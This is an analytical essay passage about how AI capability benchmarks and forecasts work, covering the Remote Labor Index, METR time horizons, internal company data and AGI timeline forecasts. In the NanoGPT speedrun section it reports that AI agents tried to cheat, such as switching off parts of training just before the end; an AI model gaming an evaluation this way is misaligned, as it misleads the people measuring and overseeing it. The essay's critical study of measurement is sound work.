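The Remote Labor Index, like a trial with a real shop, is expensive to run. Judging a single AI agent takes about 137 hours, because three judges each spend an average of 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects. If Fable 5 had used its full budget on every project, the computing would have cost $36,000. Scale Labs accepts that this makes it hard to test new systems often. The designers partly address the problem by using the AI judge to track relative progress and keeping human judges for the automation rate. That should be enough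 for most forecasting questions.

Critics can also object that the scores depend too much on the judges' taste. No client is paying, so a judge has to imagine what a reasonable client would accept. A judge who has just seen the professional's logo might mark down a good logo in a different style. The designers reply that they tell judges to set aside personal preferences, and that they require written reasons and take a majority vote. But these rules do little to correct a preference for the professional's version if all three judges share it.

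This also makes it hard to say what score is human-level. A second freelancer with the same brief would probably not score 100% either, since some competent work is worse than the reference. If good freelancers would score 70%, an AI system that scores 75% is already better by this measure. Anyone who wants to use the index as a test for AGI should first have other professionals do a sample of the projects.

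The choice of fields can raise or lower the score. The index leaves out back-end programming because judges can't easily inspect it on the web platform they use. This may lower the score, since AI systems are strong programmers. But the index also leaves out tutoring, project management and other jobs that involve clients or colleagues, which might be much harder for AI systems. On Agents' Last Exam, for example, Clauday reports scores above 60% in computational mathematics and agriculture, and below 30% in visual media and education.

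Mazeika and colleagues reply that their index is the broadest of its kind and that its projects take about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. They also accept that a system with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the work they left out. Because of these exclusions, the index covers only part of what Ng wants to test. For example, every brief contains enough information to finish the project, so the AI never has to ask a client questions.

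The most serious objection is that the 240 projects are themselves a fixed benchmark, so developers can train for similar work. To prevent leaks, the designers published only ten projects and keep the other 230 private. They say they use only the private ones for scoring, but the published percentages are fractions of 240, so the public ones appear to count too. Memorising all ten would add at most 4.2 percentage points. As with FrontierMath, outsiders can't check the private material for errors. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* currently labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

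The projects will also become less typical of freelance work. Clients commissioned most of the projects with known dates in the five years before the index came out. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows and that clients are combining skills in new ways.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a system able to do all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as well. This is plausible, but it would take new projects to show whether a system that scores highly on the old ones has overfitted to that kind of work. At the original average price of $41, another 550 work samples would cost about $22,500, plus the staff time to check them. A forecasting question could require a system to reach the threshold on a new set that the organisers bought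 after the system's release.

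## Whether benchmark results carry over to real software and research work

Few forecasters can wait for someone to buy and judge a new set of freelance projects. Many rely instead on METR's time horizons, which convert a model's benchmark results into hours of human work. A horizon of 40 hours seems to mean that a manager could give the model a week's work with an even chance of it being finished. Checking this requires looking at how METR calculates the horizon and how well models do the work that engineers and researchers actually give them.

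### From human hours to a horizon

METR starts by paying skilled people to do its tasks and timing them. In one task, which Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, uses as an example, a programmer has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run faster. This takes about eight hours. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The curve uses the logarithm of that time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to 20. One way to write it is:

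P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which P(t) is 0.8 on the same curve. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which makes β about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. The data can hardly support the three-minute figure, but the figure shows why an employer who needs reliability shouldn't assume that a model with a ten-hour horizon can reliably complete ten-hour tasks.

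The two horizons can also show different amounts of progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes was a record in December 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

The human times are uncertain. METR gave its workers at most eight hours and counted only the people who finished, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. If slow workers tend to give up, the recorded times are too short and the horizons come out too low. For longer tasks, METR often has no measured time. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes many of the times for these tasks as "guesstimated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Measuring these times would be expensive, because METR pays at least $50 an hour and one attempt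 at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off their jobs to attempt one.

METR also had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could no longer determine the upper limit of its abilities. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

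### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Its original paper lists the differences, and Witkin quotes several of them in *Against the METR graph*. Software scores every task automatically, so success can't depend much on taste or on deciding what is worth doing. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone else. Few tasks require it to conserve a scarce resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. An engineer at a bank, by contrast, may need another team's permission to change a program and could stop customers' payments with one wrong command.

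Models did much worse on METR's less structured tasks even in the original study. The benchmark can still rule out some abilities, even if it can't confirm them, because a model that can't finish a tidy eight-hour task is unlikely to finish a messy one. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

The horizon can also understate what a model can do when a task is unusually clear. Cotra's post mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer), and one that converted a very large game. Each project would take a person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect but better than their measured horizons suggested. Writing a compiler is close to an ideal task for an AI agent because the compiler's required behaviour is written down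 in detail and the agent can test its work thousands of times.

The time a person needs is only one part of what makes a task difficult. A forecaster who knows only that a job takes a person a week can't tell whether it will be easier or harder for an agent than METR's week-long tasks.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR tried to fix both problems in its update of 20 November 2026. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it tested public models on a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would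 grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original paper's doubling time of seven months.

Both figures are uncertain. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so if METR's staff estimate 40 hours for a task that would really take 25, the horizon is too long by the same proportion. An error that affects all the long tasks equally would distort the doubling time less. But if people overestimate very long tasks more than moderately long ones, the newest models will seem to have improved faster than they did.

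Comparing Astra with one earlier model is weak evidence of how fast the time horizon is growing. The estimated horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 for Astra in September, doubling about every four months. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its uncertainty interval, the doubling time was little more than two months, and if it was at the top, there was no growth. The long-term trend is credible because many models over several years lie close to it.

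Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations that its own researchers could use, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

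Models are improving at the design task, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Apparently, a design can narrowly clear that bar without being one a researcher would choose to run. Few proposals by human researchers would be chosen either, so the zero would be easier to interpret alongside a human success rate.

METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects that trends on them will stay hard to establish. This is partly because nobody can score such work automatically, which also makes it harder to train models to do it. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AGI is not a milestone, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results. The update is evidence that AI performance is growing fast on work with checkable answers, but it gives forecasters no comparable growth rate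 for work such as choosing a research direction.

### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how their models perform on real work because their staff delegate tasks to the models all day. OpenAI published its first figures on this in September 2026 and a longer series in November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own doubled for work that would take a person two to four hours and nearly tripled for work that would take four to eight hours.

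The table compares these rates with what METR's curve would predict for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Each prediction is for the middle of the range. The lower figure assumes a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons as wide as Opus 4.5's, and the higher figure assumes the fivefold gap in METR's original paper.

| Human time | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October | Prediction from a 40-hour horizon |
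|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 82–91% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 76–84% |

By October, OpenAI's researchers presumably had Astra or something better, but agents did only about half as well on the company's own tasks as their benchmark results would suggest.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, so a single time horizon for "research" averages over large differences. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 58%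 for analytical work as a whole.

Google published a similar chart for one period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay on forecasts of AI progress, the author and investor Ramez Naam combines the two companies' data. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also predicts these 80% horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, using the rule that every five additional points double the horizon. The prediction is 41 times as long as his estimate for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

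Naam concludes that the charts are "badly misleading" about current abilities and future growth. His multiples imply benchmark horizons of about six hours for Google's model and nine for OpenAI's. These estimates are reasonable, since a 50% horizon of 40 hours divided by METR's usual factor of five is eight hours. Any problem with his comparison more likely comes from the company data.

### How much of the gap is real

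Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools break. He says such uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to these failures. If 15% of requests are bound to fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only about a third. If 20% of requests are bound to fail, the agent never reaches 80% on tasks of any length.

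OpenAI's published rates show the same sensitivity. A logistic curve through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's adjusted estimate. But the data start at two-hour tasks, so the 80% figure comes from extending the curve to much shorter ones. If the success rate on the longer tasks were five percentage points higher or lower, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 2 to 36 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay between 1.8 and 2.4 hours. Success rates on shorter tasks would make the 80% estimate much more precise.

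The 50% point is therefore a better basis for comparison. At that point, METR's work week is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, which is still a very large gap but only around half of Naam's figure for OpenAI.

The choice of 80% also affects his claim about growth. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. It rose to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling roughly every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at longer tasks, but vague requests, broken tools or carelessness may have kept them from becoming reliable on short ones.

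Another part of the gap comes from whose hours each side counts. METR times skilled people who are often new to the particular program or problem, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to its own researchers, who know their code well. Naam reports that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than METR's workers. If OpenAI's researchers are three times faster than those workers, the 18-fold gap shrinks to six, and if they are ten times faster, to less than two. Naam replies that his gaps are wider than tenfold, and at the 80% point a factor of three or four would remain. Timing OpenAI's researchers on METR's tasks would be the most useful way to settle this, but nobody has done it.

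OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as models improved, which can hide progress. For example, a researcher might delegate 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones in March, and the agent might complete 40% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. In October, she might trust it more and delegate 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, of which it completes 60% and 25%. The agent's success rate would have risen by 20 points on easy tasks and 15 points on hard ones, but its overall success rate would have risen only from 34% to 39%.

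The rates may also be too high as a measure of everything a researcher does, because researchers don't hand over work that they expect an agent to ruin. Staff working on safety and on the later stages of training said that people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped to carry them out. Some staff working on the first stage of training did develop ideas with an agent.

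Finally, METR's main suite and OpenAI's data count success differently. In METR's suite, an agent succeeds at a task if its work passes an automatic check. In OpenAI's data, an agent that works for six hours and needs one correction has not completed the task on its own, although it may have saved the researcher most of a day. But TechRadar notes that finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix, and an automatic check could miss these.

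These adjustments could account for most of Naam's gap, but probably not all of it. Some of them would also make the comparison less relevant to AGI. Removing vague requests, for example, is fair if the aim is to compare agents on equal tasks. But supporters of open-ended tests would say handling vague requests is the most important part of the job, since a good colleague would find out what the person wanted.

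### Code reviews and research trials

Researchers can avoid the problem of human hours by asking a project's maintainers whether they would use what the agent produced. METR did this with solutions to problems from SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software repairs. Maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026)).

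A model that scores 80% would then produce code that maintainers accept for about 40% of the problems. If maintainers accepted only half of the passing solutions at every task length, the model would have no 80% horizon for acceptable code, because even a perfect test score would mean 50% acceptance. But poor style is often easier to fix than a wrong solution, and human programmers also revise their work after a review, so rejected code can still be useful even though it needs more work after passing the tests.

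METR also tried agents on a real optimisation project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated that each further 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with contributors and a model's estimates of their effort. METR then had six AI models start from an already fast version, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs.

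The two best agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%. The project's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, although most were unoriginal. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

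This test is useful because success is easy to measure and the agent still has to decide what to try. Its main weakness is that it is out of date, since METR didn't include Fable 5, Opus 5 or Astra. METR also left out the most common arrangement, in which a person chooses the direction and an agent does much of the work.

### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence that benchmark gains matter comes from Anthropic. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent 11 weeks at the company and published its assessment on 5 November.

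METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. After weighing all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

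The estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. METR's figure, a speed-up of 1.9 times, is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported earlier because it includes newer internal models, according to Infobae. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. If it is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

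The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much larger figure from polls and interviews, in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure is accurate for individuals, the company's gain could be much smaller. If AI does half of the work 12 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

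Readers can't check most of the argument. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, along with most of the evidence METR found convincing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the removed material is proprietary and could help competitors. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

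METR's most important caveat is that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. This makes the evidence partly circular. If AI agents are good at the kind of work that raises benchmark scores, those scores will rise faster, whether or not the new models improve as much at running a shop or choosing a research question. METR adds that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast. It also says that its estimate may be too low as a guide to the future, because further automation could speed up progress again.

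There are other explanations for part of the rise. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for much of this time, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but more staff or more computing for experiments could still have contributed. OpenAI's figures are also less dramatic. By its internal version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for leading models since late 2024, although the two numbers cover different periods and models.

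OpenAI's agents can be useful to its researchers despite their low success rates. When the company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. An unreliable agent can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose it has a 35% chance of completing a six-hour task and a researcher can check the result in half an hour. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends 4.4 hours on average and saves more than a quarter of her time. If checking takes more than about two hours, she would be faster without the agent. The time people need to check agents' work therefore matters for forecasting faster AI research, but replacing researchers would require success rates much closer to 100%.

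## How the choice of definition changes the expected date

An AI company could stop needing its human programmers years before AI systems can do every office job, and even longer before machines can do every job. Forecasters have given dates for all three events, ranging from 2027 to 2116, and readers often take each date as a forecast of AGI.

The forecasts in the table below come from Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project. AI Impacts is a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting organisation known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a date for the automation of coding. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland,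 Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast the arrival of more advanced systems.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date or probability | Date of forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI, which meets four fixed criteria | August 2028 | July 2026 | None |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, which meets four harder criteria | October 2032 | July 2026 | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | November 2027 | August 2026 | Progress is as fast as is technically feasible |
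| Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 | August 2026 | Progress is as fast as is technically feasible |
| Eli Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 | August 2026 | Progress is as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
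| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI: at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
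| AI Impacts | High-level machine intelligence: machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 2023 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 2023 | None |

A forecast that assumes AGI will arrive by a certain deadline can give an earlier date than the forecasters expect overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median chance of 80% that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the panel's median date is 2050. Its overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%, so its overall median date is later than 2050. This calculation is rough because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

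A single median also doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo was much more confident, giving a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts tested how wording affects these dates in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It randomly assigned respondents to estimate when machines would be able to do either every task or every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

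These dates are in a strange order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations are mostly made of tasks. Full automation of labour should then be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Because the two groups were randomly assigned, they probably had similar views about AI, so the 69-year gap must come mainly from how AI Impacts asked the questions.

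AI Impacts was not certain what caused the gap, but the two sets of questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". People asked about occupations had to give dates for several particular ones before giving a date for all of them, and thinking about what a surgeon does, for example, may have made full automation harder to imagine. Only people given the task question had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some researchers may also have thought of a task as short and well defined, and of an occupation as including responsibility, relationships and months of changing demands. Proponents of open-ended tests make a similar argument.

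The gap was much smaller for early dates. The forecasts gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. In the 2022 survey, the median dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so both moved earlier within a year but stayed far apart. When AI Impacts published the 2023 results in January 2024, a newspaper could have cited them to report either that AI researchers expected machines to surpass workers by 2047 or that they did not expect this until the next century. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, so the 2023 dates are now useful only for showing the effect of wording.

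### From a time horizon to a date

Forecasters who extrapolate from METR's time horizons have to make a similar choice, but the effect is easier to calculate. They need a present horizon, a doubling time and a target horizon that they think marks the milestone. The rule is:

months to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm counts doublings. Going from one hour to eight takes three, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

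METR's reported figures for November 2026 are a horizon of about 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, an AI system would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one work year, in about 20 months, in summer 2028, because the target is 50 times the present horizon, or 5.6 doublings. Naam's disputed estimate of the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI is 16 minutes. The target is 7,500 times as long, or 12.9 doublings, so an AI system would reach it in about 46 months, in autumn 2030.

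The 40-hour figure is for 50% success and the 16-minute figure is for 80%, so they aren't directly comparable. The next table adds two starting points for a fairer comparison. The first is about eight hours at 80% success, which comes from applying METR's usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons to the 40 hours. The second is about 2.2 hours at 50% success, which comes from the curve through OpenAI's success rates. The last column uses the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper.

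| Starting horizon | Success rate | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks) | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 8 hours (METR's tasks) | 80% | 29 | 56 |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's work) | 50% | 35 | 69 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's work) | 80% | 46 | 90 |

With the faster doubling time, the two original estimates are 26 months apart. About eight of those months come from requiring 80% success instead of 50%, and the other 18 from using OpenAI's real work instead of METR's tasks. The expected date also depends on the target. A forecaster who thinks a month of human work (about 167 hours) is enough would expect an AI system to go from 40 hours to that target in only seven months.

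All of these figures assume a constant doubling time, but there are arguments for expecting it to shorten or lengthen. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an earlier METR update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets and the compute spent on it could no longer grow so quickly. If tenfold growth lasts one more year and then falls to the pre-2024 rate of threefold a year, the 40-hour starting point reaches a work year in about 30 months instead of 20, and the 16-minute starting point takes seven years.

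The trend could also accelerate. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the two original estimates would fall to about 16 and 27 months. The doubling times would add up to only 36 months, so the horizon would grow without limit within that period. The choice of target would then matter much less than under steady growth, since a horizon of ten years would follow soon after a horizon of one.

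### How the AI Futures Project dates the automated coder

A 2,000-hour time horizon matters to a forecast only if the forecaster can connect it to a real-world event, such as an AI company no longer needing programmers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to make this connection. It tracks effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in how efficiently AI systems learn from it. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model uses past data on horizons to convert it into an amount of effective compute. The model then estimates when companies will reach that amount, taking into account how much AI helps with AI research.

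The required horizon is a judgement, and the AI Futures Project has changed it. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One of four reasons was a cut in the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one. By the simple rule, dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if horizons double every four months. The cut explains perhaps a third of the shift, and less if the trend accelerates. The milestone was still the point at which an AI company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but the forecasters now thought a shorter horizon would show that it had been reached.

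By August the AI Futures Project had listed "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and it is unclear whether any finite horizon does. An engineer's job isn't a series of separate year-long tasks, so an AI system that completes 80% of such tasks might still be a poor replacement for a team. The project also found that people disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend will accelerate, and this disagreement can lead to very different dates.

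The project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the project assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier. The full model also lets progress speed up as AI automates more of the work.

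The main difficulty with this method is estimating the present uplift. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, although it thought the result was too low because developers who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. If everything else in Kokotajlo's calculation stays the same, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030 for an automated coder, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

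The doubling time is also uncertain. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. But the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months allows for some of this mismatch and for the more cautious views of colleagues he trusts.

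The AI Futures Project's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, but the date it gives depends on a revenue threshold that has not been agreed. In its December 2025 post, the project calculated that revenue of $20 billion, growing 4.1 times a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It added that nobody knows which level of revenue counts as AGI. If the threshold were $1 trillion, the same trend would reach it in autumn 2028.

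In August, all three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence. But one forecaster chose the inputs for all three, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than if different people had chosen them. The project's members admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift figures.

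### The November forecasts

In August, Kokotajlo forecast a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the new update thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they read as showing that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

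Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI systems' "research taste", their judgement about which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
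| Extrapolate the speed-up that comes with each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's report or on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work. If those sources overstate the acceleration, several of the dates will all be too early. The February estimate is probably the weakest, because it depends on a small minority of the model's runs. The model gave the true result less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong in ways that keeping only its fastest runs can't correct. The forecasters looked for an explanation of this error but reached no strong conclusion. The estimated date moves later when they also require the runs to match a 1.2-fold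 speed-up in May.

Outsiders also can't easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and reports that Cotra, who takes the danger of very fast progress seriously, also wants far more and better evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the same evidence but is less confident about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland made that change over three months without changing his definition.

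### Why the dates differ

Forecasters disagree about which milestone to forecast, how reliable a system must be, whether it needs a body, whether to count feasibility or actual use, and how fast AI will improve. Some of these disagreements change the expected date much more than others.

The choice of milestone alone can change one person's date by years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have 50% horizons of years or even decades on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly less than 30%. Someone who defined AGI by the software tasks would therefore expect it at least two years before someone who defined it by the full automation of AI research, even if both agreed with every prediction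 in the post.

The time between milestones also depends on what a forecaster expects to happen after the first one. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year, because automated researchers quickly improve their successors. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that the same steps would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. For people who expect this feedback, defining AGI as superintelligence rather than automated coding changes the date by a year or two. Someone who thinks that slow experiments or a chip shortage will limit automated research could put the same two milestones decades apart. Clearer definitions would help these forecasters identify their disagreement but wouldn't resolve it.

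The required success rate matters less, but it is still important. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's best-known graph requires only 50% success, when unreliability is the central weakness of generative AI. He wants results at 95% or 99%. We can estimate the effect of his stricter standard with METR's usual curve, on which the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one.

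| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Extra months, doubling every 3.6 months | Extra months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/5 | 8 | 16 |
| 95% | 1/31 | 18 | 35 |
| 99% | 1/207 | 28 | 54 |

Marcus's standard would therefore delay the date by 1.5 to 4.5 years if reliability improves along with the horizon, but it may not. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks between March and October without becoming much more reliable on short ones. If that continues, an AI system could in 2028 succeed at 50% of tasks that take a person a work year and still fail a 99% standard many years later.

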